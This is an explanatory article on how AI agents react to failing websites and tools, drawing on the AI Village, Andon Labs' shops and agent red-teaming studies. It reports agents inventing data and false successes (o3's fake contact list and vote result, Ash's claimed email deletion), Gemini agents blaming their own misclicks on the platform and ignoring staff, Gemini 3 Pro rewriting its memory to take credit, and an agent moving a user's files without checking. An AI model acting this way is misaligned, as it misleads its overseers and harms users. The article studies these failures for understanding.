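# How unreliable websites and failing tools lead AI agents to report false success, escalate or quit

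## What happens when a website or tool fails an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. An agent asked to open an online shop, for example, fills in forms, uploads pictures, presses buttons and reads what comes back, often for hours with nobody watching. Websites and tools fail during this work, just as they do for people. Pages hang, logins expire, and payment services decline cards without giving a reason. Some agents then report a success that never happened, some raise an alarm, and some abandon work they could still have finished.

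Much of this is less puzzling once one knows how little of the website ever reaches the model.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and outputs text. The software around it, called the scaffold, does everything else. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who want the company's Claude models to operate a desktop, describes the cycle. The model is given a task and a list of tools. It outputs a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do one thing, such as click at a certain point. The developer's program carries out the request on a computer to which the model has no direct connection, captures the result and sends it back. The model then outputs the next tool call. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The sample code treats a reply without a tool call as a completed task and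 does not check whether the task is complete.

Suppose an agent has written a listing for a T-shirt and has to press "Publish". It finds the button in a screenshot and requests a left click 640 pixels from the left and 400 from the top. The scaffold clicks there and returns a short text. Anthropic says "OK" is enough, while the sample code returns the coordinates of the click. Either text means only that the scaffold sent a click. The model can learn whether there was a button under the pointer, and whether the shop's server saved anything, only from a further observation, usually a new screenshot.

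Models can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The scaffold runs them in order and skips the rest after the first failure, because the model planned the later actions assuming the earlier ones would work. This safeguard works only if the scaffold detects the failure. If the click does nothing and raises no error, the scaffold still types the text into whatever part of the page has focus.

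With a programming interface (API), the scaffold instead sends the shop's server a structured request to publish a particular product, and the server replies with a status code and often the updated record. The agent can't click in the wrong place, and a failure usually comes with an error code and a message. The reply can still mislead, because some servers accept a request at once and fail to process it later. Other tools fall between clicking on a screenshot and calling an API. Playwright, a browser-automation tool, gives each element of a page a reference, so an agent can request a click on the "Submit" element without giving coordinates. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* returns page text, screenshots, the state of the browser's tabs and the accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page's labelled elements like those screen readers use. But many websites offer outside agents no API,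 or one that covers only some functions, and then the agent goes back to clicking on a screenshot.

### One click, five kinds of trouble

The easiest case is an explicit error. The scaffold returns a result with an error flag, or the page displays a message that the server could not save the listing. The agent then knows that something failed, though perhaps not why. Timeouts are harder to handle than other explicit errors because the server may have published the T-shirt listing just before the connection dropped. A second click could then create a duplicate listing or, with a payment, charge the card twice.

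In a silent failure, the scaffold returns "OK" and the page may even display "Saved", but the T-shirt the agent tried to add is not in the shop. Another screenshot of the same page will not reveal the problem, so the agent would have to open the customer's view of the shop and look for the product.

Feedback can also be ambiguous. A button may turn grey and stay grey, or the page may return to the product list without a message, and either could mean success or failure. Sometimes the cause is timing. A screenshot taken before the page updates still shows the old page, so a click that worked appears to have done nothing. Anthropic suggests that developers make the scaffold wait after a click, for half a second in its example, so that the page can update.

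A site that is working properly can also block an action deliberately. It may show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), limit the rate of requests, or require an identity check with a phone code or a passport. The owner wants the action to stop there, at least until a person steps in. More clicks will not get the T-shirt published, and they can prolong the wait under a rate limit.

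Finally, the agent may have missed the button. If a click lands on blank space next to "Publish", the scaffold still returns "OK", and the screenshot can look the same as it would if the button were broken. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice attributes misclicks to very small targets, similar elements close together, low resolution and vague instructions. If all clicks miss in the same direction, the developer's program has probably applied coordinates from a shrunken screenshot to a larger screen without converting them. In that case, the fault is in the scaffold rather than the website or the agent.

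To tell these cases apart, an agent has to check a second way, such as by reloading the page, looking at the public shop page, or clicking a button that is known to work. Agents do not reliably do this. Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded" without checking, and recommends a prompt that requires Claude to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step worked.

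### What an agent can do next

| Response | At the "Publish" button | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Click again | The fault looks temporary and a duplicate would do no harm |
| Diagnose | Reload, zoom in, open the public shop page | Nearly always, and especially before a costly step |
| Work around | Use the keyboard, or the shop's API | The agent has permission to use the other route |
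| Report honestly | "I clicked Publish, but the shirt is not in the shop" | Always |
| Report false success | "The shirt is live" | Never |
| Escalate | Ask the shop's owner to pass the identity check | The agent lacks the access, the authority or a working tool, and the request is in proportion to the problem |
| Quit | Leave the draft and do nothing more | Not while a permitted route remains; if none does, stopping with an honest report is right |

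The kind of failure matters more here than how persistent the agent is. Using the keyboard when a mouse click doesn't register is sensible, but finding a way around an identity check is an attempt to defeat a deliberate control, even if the agent means to help. An agent that stops to ask for help will score zero on a test that counts only published T-shirts, even when asking was the best option.

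*On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna, the AI agent that runs the San Francisco shop Andon Market, describes what looks like a sound escalation. Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone. But when a checkout tool broke, it immediately took the problem to its human "Board", reasoning that it could not work around broken infrastructure. Because this is Luna's own account, it is better evidence of the agent's escalation policy than of what happened.

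Agents can make false reports even when no website is broken. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent orders to an agent called Vendo. While handling dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as procured when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from the company behind both Luna and Vendo, gives two reasons why its agents misinform customers about orders: the correct information no longer fits into the model's input, or the agent fails to check with a tool before it answers. Any argument that failing tools cause false reports has to account for how often agents make them when tools are working.

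### Why long tasks make failure routine

If each action had a hypothetical 2% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that 50 actions would all succeed would be 0.98^50, or about 0.36. A task of 50 actions would therefore contain at least one failure about 64% of the time, and a task of 100 actions about 87% of the time. For an agent to complete 50 actions without a failure 95% of the time, the failure rate would have to be roughly 0.1% per action.

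An agent will notice and repair many of these failures. But if one in five is silent, 0.4% of actions fail silently, and the chance of at least one silent failure over 50 actions is still 18%.

Real failures are not independent. A broken form fails on every attempt, and a wrongly scaled screen shifts every click. At the same average failure rate, this clustering leaves more tasks unaffected than independent failures would and concentrates the failures in the rest, where an agent may click the same broken button 20 times in a row.

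### What memory keeps of a failure

A model retains nothing between sessions except what the scaffold puts back into its input, and the context window limits the size of that input. Agents on long jobs therefore need persistent memory, which consists of notes they write and the scaffold feeds back to them in later sessions. The AI Village, a public project in which agents pursue open-ended goals on real websites, has a typical system. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the scaffold prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down what to remember, adds the entry to the agent's memory, and starts a fresh session. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it.

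At the 2% rate, more than half of such 40-action stretches would contain a failure, so it matters what the agent's notes record about it. Suppose the "Publish" button went grey and the agent took that for success. The screenshot drops out of the input at the end of the session, but the note "T-shirt listing published" stays. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, describes how conclusions survive repeated summaries while the doubts that should accompany them are lost. Agents often catch a mismatch within a session by going back to their action logs, but a later session starts from the conclusion.

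Errors of the opposite kind persist too. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that during a merchandise-selling contest between agents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect the next misclick to be a system bug too. Tekofsky leaves open whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same pattern.

Agents also forget things. Binksmith writes that a Village agent may stop noting that it has a Twitter account and never post again. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Village agents can query a searchable record of the Village's history, but Kozobarich found that this record had still not become part of their working memory.

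### The AI Village

The AI Digest, a charitable research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, started the Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google Workspace account with email, and an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agents talk to each other in group chats. The organisers set a new goal most weeks, such as planning an event or playing a chess tournament. Kozobarich counted 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

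Binksmith estimates that people intervene little, with an opening message and perhaps one to four corrections a week. Agents must request approval before they contact strangers. In the first months, any viewer could write in the chat, and viewers both helped agents that were stuck and sent them on errands, so the early records mix the agents' own conduct with human intervention.

The agents work under different conditions, which matters when comparing models. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images and works only through typed commands, so it never has to find a "Publish" button on a screen. Gemini agents get an extra instruction to look up an element's pixel coordinates before every click, because they kept making mistakes without it. To test whether the scaffold was holding agents back, the organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold for four months and noticed no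 major difference.

Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs". They show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often. Each model runs as a single copy with a single memory, and the agents influence each other. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. The project ran 19 models on 16 goals between April and December 2025. Tekofsky found that the later models were much steadier, and that Gemini 3 Pro kept working through the kinds of setbacks that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up.

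### Andon Labs and its shops

Andon Labs is a start-up that puts agents in charge of real businesses to find safety problems before they do wider harm. According to *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of its investors, the company was founded in 2023 and holds that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". It began with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and moved on to physical machines. In 2025 it ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic explains that the shopkeeper was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, which could search the web and email Andon Labs' staff for physical help. In a second phase, Anthropic added a web browser and a tool for creating payment links, but gave the agent no way to pay, so that a person had to check every purchase.

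By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. The businesses have since grown. At Andon Market, Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona, the agent at a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The simulation also continues. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that runs models one at a time through five simulated years, with delays and hostile suppliers built in.

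The company is reporting on its own product, which it views favorably. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better than the vending agent. Retail has gone worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of press reports from September, reported that Luna had $60,000 left of an original $100,000.

In the shops, it is also hard to tell tool failures from other problems. Customers try to trick the vending agents, usually several times a day at each site, and Andon Labs welcomes this as free safety testing. Its staff handle refunds by hand, so when a refund does not arrive, the payment system may be working and the agent may only be waiting for them to reply.

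## Was the platform broken, or did the agent make a mistake?

Failures are easier to diagnose in the AI Village than in the shops, because the project keeps transcripts of what every agent does and its staff can inspect an agent's computer. But AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the log of a contest in the summer of 2025, is mostly a narrative that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The logs of other Village goals have the same form. The staff's own messages are more reliable, and their report of the contest's results contradicts the narrative.

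### Obstacles that were really there

The contest began on 26 June 2025, the Village's Day 86. Four agents each had to open a merchandise shop, and the one with the most profit would win. They ran into CAPTCHAs almost immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked viewers to solve theirs, and viewers did. OpenAI's o3 had picked Redbubble, a marketplace for printed goods. The site was working as its owners intended, but o3 got stuck in an endless series of claw-machine puzzles, looking for a toy aeroplane.

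The organisers closed the group chat to viewers partway through the contest. In August they added a feature called "human use", which lets agents ask people to do things for them. According to *Holiday*, AI Digest's log for that week, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately used it to ask for a photograph of somebody's surroundings and received a picture of a garden. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who write as regular viewers with no tie to the project, describe in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* a form for requesting help with single tasks that only a person can do, such as solving CAPTCHAs. AI Digest reports that CAPTCHAs and platform errors still held up recruitment in September, when the agents ran an experiment on human subjects. The agents collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed.

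*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo et al., 2025) collected 225 CAPTCHA puzzles of 20 kinds. The best agent, which ran on o3, solved 40.0% of them, while people solved 93.3%, so o3's trouble at Redbubble is unsurprising. In *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Roundtable tested three other models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 and told them to give up after five puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. There were only 75 trials, and Roundtable has a commercial interest in the subject because it is building systems that check whether a visitor is human.

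Roundtable also noticed the agents treating a working page as broken. Some of the puzzles replace a picture after the visitor clicks on it, and the agents often took the new picture for an error and tried to undo or repeat their clicks.

In a more recent and more detailed test, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran eight agents on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA. On a clean page, the average success rate ranged from 9.4% for Qwen-Max to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then applied a stricter rule to eight of the ten kinds, accepting a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags also fitted the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best agent under the stricter rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. Part of the difficulty was that models in the middle of the ranking often identified the right target but clicked or dragged in slightly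 the wrong place. So although a CAPTCHA is a real obstacle, the agent's own mistakes are partly responsible for its failures.

Sites also restrict what an agent may do once it has an account. o3 opened its shop around Day 98 and tried to advertise it, but Reddit's automatic moderator removed every post, and Hacker News locked o3 out with a warning about CAPTCHA abuse. In June 2026 several agents found that GitHub had banned their accounts, according to a staff message in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). Waiting gets an agent past an ordinary rate limit but does not restore a banned account, so an agent that mistakes a ban for a rate limit will keep trying without success.

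Many document and product editors save in the background and never clearly confirm that a change went through, which makes failures harder to notice. The contest agents used Printful, a service that prints T-shirts to order. Its product editor requires a separate click for every size. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), which covers the two days after the contest, reports that most of the agents' shirts were on sale in a single size, and that one viewer, offered no other size, had bought an XS they could not wear. Claude Opus 4 then tried to add the missing sizes and believed it had succeeded, but Printful had saved only 5XL.

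An unclear page can also make a successful action look like a failure. In *The best lack all conviction*, Davis (2025) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 replied to his comment on its Substack newsletter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then searched its own newsletter instead of Opus's and announced that it could find no such comment. Opus checked by clicking a comment icon with a "1" beside it, which opened an empty reply box. It concluded that it had never replied, told the other agents that it had hallucinated the reply, and posted another. Both replies were visible on the post's main page.

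### The merch store contest

Gemini 2.5 Pro had recent reason to distrust its computer when the contest began, because in the preceding days its clicks had not registered and its typing had lagged. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, the log for that week, the agent investigated from the command line, traced the problem to a graphics component of Firefox and switched off hardware acceleration. Its browser worked again on Day 85, the day before the contest. The fault may well have been real, since the clicks failed before the change and worked after it, but the agent could also have started clicking more accurately for some other reason.

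The account of the contest comes from *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, a memoir by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the contestants. The Village's staff inserted notes where they disagreed with it.

Gemini spent part of the first two days choosing between suppliers and trying to open an account. Meanwhile, viewers flooded the chat with invented market news, first of a crash in squirrel merchandise and then of a boom in Japanese bears. Gemini dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. It then reported that Printful's "Publish" button did not respond and that a drawing program, XPaint, opened whenever it tried to proceed. On Day 98, it said it could not reach the folder with its design files. It went on to report failures in its terminal, then its browser and, on Day 99, Gmail.

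On 9 July 2025, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post without verifying an email address. Carrigan (2025), in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, reproduces part of the text and wonders whether it is the first well-documented case of a language model publishing such a message without direct instruction. Gemini described itself as "trapped by a series of catastrophic system failures" and blamed "a fundamentally broken environment". It also wrote that it could not contact the administrators, although it had already emailed the Village's help desk and ignored the staff's reply.

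Two staff members, Zak and Larissa, stepped in on Day 100. Zak found that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing the scaffold's tool for looking up pixel coordinates. The staff then restarted the whole system.

| Gemini's account | The staff's notes |
|---|---|
| A bug in Firefox's password manager blocked the sign-up form | The password manager was not to blame |
| "Publish" was dead, XPaint kept opening, the design files were out of reach | Most such "bugs" were misclicks and wrongly filled fields |
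| The terminal broke | There was a real fault in the terminal's scaffolding at one point |
| Gmail's interface failed, so it could not email for help | It had emailed the help desk and ignored the reply |
| It raced to list the T-shirt with a day left, and settled on Redbubble | Its Printful shop was open 13 days before the end and had the shirt 5 days before; the Redbubble shop apparently never opened |

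The staff wrote "most" and did not go through the list item by item, but some items are easy to explain. A drawing program would seem to open by itself if a click missed the browser and hit a launcher on the desktop. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw a later case of this kind, in which Gemini clicked on a chat icon that did not exist and the calculator opened. The agents recorded this as the "chat-to-calculator bug".

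The restart could have fixed a browser fault, so Gemini's partial recovery does not by itself show that misclicks were the cause. But new problems appeared soon afterwards, which fits continued misclicking better than a faulty machine. Tekofsky, reviewing the year for the project, also attributes the whole episode to misclicks and says it lasted about two weeks. Besides the instruction to look up coordinates, Binksmith quotes a second reminder that Gemini agents now get, never to click and type in the same response.

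On Day 106 Adam, the Village's director, looked into the Printful accounts and announced the results.

| Agent | Orders the agent thought it had | Actual orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 40 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 0 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4 | $106 | $22 |

Three of the four agents were wrong about their own sales, and two of them had made sales they didn't know about. Adam thought that Opus had misread the interface and that o3 and Gemini had not checked their order pages recently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later repeated the mistakes in its narrative, writing that Gemini never listed a product and o3 sold nothing, which is what those agents believed at the time.

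Two buttons that seemed broken failed because of what the agents had entered. Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that did nothing, searched the browser's developer console for the cause and tried other platforms. Then a viewer pointed out that its store name was too long, and the button worked with a shorter one. After the contest, Gemini emailed the help desk about critical issues when a "Continue" button didn't respond. The same viewer noticed that Gemini had priced a shirt below what Printful charges to make it.

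The agents may have clicked accurately in these cases. The form had rejected something they typed, and they did not know it. Either they overlooked the reason Printful displayed, or Printful displayed none, which would be a real defect, though not the one they reported. When a button seems not to work, an agent should check the fields above it as well as whether the click landed. Neither agent seems to have rechecked the fields before a human told it what was wrong.

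### Twenty-six bugs and a correction

In late August 2025 the agents had a free week, and Gemini 2.5 Pro announced a project to document all the "platform instabilities" they had encountered. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that the agents spent most of the week on it. They were supposed to hold debates the following week, but AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* reports that they stopped debating to record more bugs, although Adam repeatedly told them to return to the debates. They also tried to reproduce the bugs and failed for 48% of them.

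That figure is some evidence that Adam was right about operator error, but it is not the proof it is taken for in the log. Real faults that come and go often can't be reproduced. Agents that share a bad habit can also reproduce a bug that does not exist, so the other 52% are not confirmed faults either. Still, an engineer would stop trusting someone if half of their bug reports led nowhere.

The catalogue kept growing in September, during the experiment on human subjects. The agents made six versions of one document, "Power Calculations", because each became inaccessible after between 8 minutes and 22 hours. Links to their Google Forms also failed, which they blamed on a bug they had numbered B-026. AI Digest reports that on Day 163 Zak told them to stop documenting interface bugs and start running the experiment. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a week-long session in which Gemini 2.5 Pro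 led the other agents in recording 26 bugs. The form bug's number suggests that this was the same list.

By December, two agents were doing this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, spent the start of another free week on an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) quotes a message Adam sent to all the agents on 9 December, Day 252. Based on many hours of watching them, he wrote that when their computers behaved unexpectedly, in the vast majority of cases it was because "you accidentally made the wrong input", and that the two Gemini agents were especially prone to misreading such mistakes.

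Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the correction, at least in its notes, where it called the day "The Great Misinterpretation" and attributed the named failures to its own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro, according to Kozobarich and Horwitz, would not take Adam's word and filed a human-use request for a volunteer to try to replicate the bugs.

This was a good idea, better than anything the agents had done in months of cataloguing. The bugs could not be replicated, and the evidence pointed to operator error. Gemini 3 Pro dropped its claims, but it rewrote the episode in its memory to say that it had debunked the bugs itself through rigorous testing, and it left out Adam's message. An agent that remembers the event this way keeps the right conclusion about those bugs but forgets that its own judgement was wrong and that a person watching from outside saw this first.

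It also wrote a "User Guide to a Stable Reality", with the law "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." That is a fair description of the preceding months, but an agent that follows it strictly will blame itself for real faults too. Later that week, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two and a half days to receive one file. It was probably clumsy, but the download program wget was also missing from its computer, which more careful clicking could not have fixed.

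Agents have continued to misattribute problems since the Atlas. In March 2026 one agent spent most of a week on bugs in a game that the Village was building. AI Digest's *Test your game* (2026) attributes the bugs to the agent's own browser cache, where a browser keeps old files to save time. An agent in this position can click and describe its screen accurately and still be reporting on a version of the game that nobody else sees. In June 2026 other agents talked Gemini 2.5 Pro out of a belief in a hostile adversary, after which everything became "a bug" again, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*.

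### What ten failed clicks are worth

After ten failed clicks, an agent can reasonably conclude that a button is broken, provided each click was a separate test.

Suppose that before the agent clicks, the odds are 1 to 19 that the button is broken, which is a probability of 5%. (All the numbers here are invented for illustration.) Bayes' rule says how to update these odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the button is broken ÷ chance of the evidence if it works)

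A broken button fails every time, so the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 if the button is broken. If the button works but the agent misses it 30% of the time, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.3^10, or about 0.0000059. Dividing 1 by this gives roughly 169,000, and multiplying by the prior odds of 1/19 gives odds of about 8,900 to 1 that the button is broken.

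Suppose instead that the agent has misjudged where the button is and keeps clicking the same wrong spot, so each click has a 90% chance of failing even though the button works. The chance of ten failures is then 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Dividing 1 by this gives only 2.9, and the odds that the button is broken become about 0.15 to 1, a probability of 13%. The agent has seen the same ten clicks with no response, but the button is still very probably fine.

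An agent does not usually know whether its misses are independent or it is repeating one wrong click, and even a small chance of the latter should make it much less certain that the button is broken. If it allows a 10% chance that it is repeating one wrong click, and a 90% chance that its misses are independent, the probability of ten failures on a working button is about 0.035. The odds that the button is broken then fall to about 1.5 to 1, from 8,900 to 1. Even a 1% chance of a repeated mistake lowers them to about 15 to 1. Almost all of the apparent certainty came from assuming that the clicks were independent, which is a bad assumption for an agent that uses the same model each time to read coordinates off near-identical screenshots.

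A single attempt by someone else avoids the problem if they find the button themselves. Each row of the table starts again from odds of 1 to 19.

| What happened | Chance of this if the button works | Odds multiplied by | Probability that it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fails 10 times, misses independent (30% each) | 0.0000059 | 169,000 | 99.99% |
| Agent fails 10 times, repeating one wrong click (90% each) | 0.35 | 2.9 | 13% |
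| Someone else, who also misses 30% of the time, fails once | 0.30 | 3.3 | 15% |
| A careful person, who misses 2% of the time, fails once | 0.02 | 50 | 72% |

One failure by a second party is slightly stronger evidence that a button is broken than ten repeats of the agent's same wrong click, even if the second party is no better at clicking than the agent normally is. One failure by a careful person is as strong as 38 of the agent's repeats. If the second party succeeds, the button is not broken, and a careful person will succeed 98% of the time when the button is fine. This is why Gemini 3 Pro could learn more from the volunteer's afternoon than from its whole Atlas.

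Starting odds of 1 to 19 that the platform was broken may be unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had apparently just repaired a real browser fault when the contest began. But even if the odds started at 50%, ten repeats of one wrong click would raise them only to 74%, which is enough to justify asking for help but not announcing that the environment is broken.

The second attempt has to be truly independent of the first. Another copy of the same model, using the same coordinate tool, may miss in the same place. An agent that has read Gemini's bug list is also a poor check, because it already expects problems.

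The agents' holiday in August 2025 is a good test case because it included a mistake and a real fault, one after the other. o3 had made a Google Form, and its link worked for o3 but gave every other agent a "Page Not Found" error. After several of them had failed independently, the agents concluded that Google's servers were at fault. Their failures showed that the link was bad but not why, since they were all using an address from o3, which had probably copied the link for editing the form instead of the one for filling it in. Zak found the correct link on Day 136, and it opened for everybody.

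Then nobody but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could type in the form. This time the agents compared their set-ups. Those that failed had a long-term support edition of Firefox, version 128.6.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the regular version 128.0.1, and they concluded that the browser was at fault. Claude's success showed that the form accepted typing, so the fault was not Google's. It did not show whether the other agents were misclicking or their browser was failing, because they were using a different version of Firefox. To find out, somebody would have had to try the form on one of the failing computers or give one of the failing agents Claude's version of Firefox.

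## How does a failed or unconfirmed action become a claim of success?

When an agent falsely reports success, it does not look for the fault, and the person who reads the report has no reason to look either. An agent that wrongly attributes its own misclick to the website has at least detected that something went wrong.

Agents have falsely reported success in four ways. Some invent data they cannot get and later treat it as real. Some mistake a failed command for a successful one. Some make up a result to replace the one a failed step should have produced. Others report work as finished without having tested it. Most of these reports are confabulations, meaning false statements that fill a gap in what the agent knows, with no stated intent to deceive. Failing tools may not explain all of these gaps, because several of the documented cases show no sign that a tool had failed.

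### Placeholders that turned into facts

The AI Village's staff once gave OpenAI's o3 a fresh memory and asked it to make a Twitter account. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3 got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders.

A placeholder does no harm while everybody remembers what it is. But a Village agent condenses its notes from time to time, and it is likely to drop the word "placeholder" when it does. If each rewrite had, hypothetically, a 90% chance of keeping the word, the word would have a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. Once the word is gone, the agent can't tell from its notes that an account name was invented, because it looks just like a real one.

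Tekofsky suspected that many of o3's false claims arose because it invented placeholder data and then forgot that it was fake, so the staff compared how often the Village's models did this. o3 did it a lot, and none of the other agents had the habit. The post gives no counts, and the staff already distrusted o3 when they made the comparison. Still, o3 invented data again while Tekofsky was writing. It could not find the data it wanted, so it created some and recorded it in its memory, where it was still labelled "synthetic" at that point.

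o3's most expensive invention was a contact list. In the spring of 2025 the agents were organising a live event, and o3 told them about a list of 93 people that did not exist. The others agreed with it, and according to Tekofsky the list cost every agent more than eight hours. The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so that was four days' work. The list may have started as a placeholder, but there is no record of a tool failing first.

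o3 also invented things when the real data was easy to get. Viewers had urged the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should keep leading the event. When they asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without looking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. At other times o3 insisted that it had a phone and could call venues, much as Anthropic's shopkeeper Claudius directed customers to a Venmo account that did not exist.

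### The folder nobody could find

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was comparing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises his post-mortem. Gupta asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran commands to create the folder and then move the files, and carried on as if they had all worked. When Gupta could not find the new folder, he asked Gemini to undo the changes. Gemini could not find the files either, and admitted "gross incompetence".

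According to Gupta, the first command failed and Gemini did not notice. On Windows, he wrote, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file. Each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only one was left. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which dates the loss to 21 July, gives the same account.

The claim that files were overwritten is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had used AI to help with the analysis, according to a quotation in the Hacker News thread about the incident, which frontpage reproduces. Commenters in the thread disputed the overwriting. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single filename, and another that it creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that overwriting would have left something under the new name, but the command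 output showed nothing there. A fourth wondered whether Gemini's sandbox, which confines the agent to its project folder, had stopped it from creating the new folder outside that project folder.

So it is not clear where the files went, or even whether the first command failed. In its confession, Gemini wrote that creating the folder "likely failed silently", but this was a guess made after the fact. Gemini did move a user's only copies without first checking that the destination existed. It could have checked with one command by listing the parent folder, if the sandbox allowed it.

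The word "silently" may be wrong too. The commenter who suspected the sandbox also noted that a command like this normally returns a code, zero for success and another number for failure. If the folder was never created, either Gemini ignored the code or the scaffold did not pass it on. One person in the thread had seen coding tools that did not report failed terminal commands to the model. An explicit error can therefore become a silent failure before it reaches the model, which cannot recover the missing code by being more careful.

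### The email that was still in the mailbox

Sometimes a command works as intended and the agent's report is still false. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and had persistent memory, email accounts and unrestricted command-line access.

A researcher, Natalie, gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent belonging to her colleague Chris, and later asked it to delete the email containing this secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email because nobody had finished setting one up. When Natalie kept pushing, Ash looked for alternatives and offered to reset its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked again, and Ash went ahead with the reset and claimed that the secret was gone.

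Ash had wiped only the email set-up on its own machine. When Chris opened the mailbox on the provider's website, the email was still there. The output of every command had been accurate, but Ash had wrongly inferred from the successful reset that the email no longer existed. The reset had also cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, so it could no longer check.

The claim then spread. The next day Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that "Nuclear options work". Soon afterwards another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information, although the deletion had never happened.

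Ash made a less obvious mistake when a researcher asked it to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and monitor whether the file went stale. It started two background scripts and announced "Setup Complete!" The scripts were running, but neither had a stopping condition, so a small request had put a permanent load on Chris's server. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left the two scripts running.

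In one case, a simple request to check did produce a complete answer, although this helped only the attacker. A researcher posing as a collaborator asked an agent called Jarvis for a list of all emails from the past 12 hours, and Jarvis returned six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, Jarvis returned the full list of 18, which it had been able to produce from the start.

Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which agents said a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. They were looking for weaknesses and did not estimate how often this happens. Ash was also under steady pressure from a person who wanted to hear that the email was gone, and most agents with a missing tool do not face that pressure.

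### A number from a file that would not render

Benchmarks are better for studying false results because their logs contain both the failed step and the final answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times with nine models on nine benchmarks and used language models to search some of the logs for odd behaviour. In one of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, agents must reproduce the results of published research with the original code.

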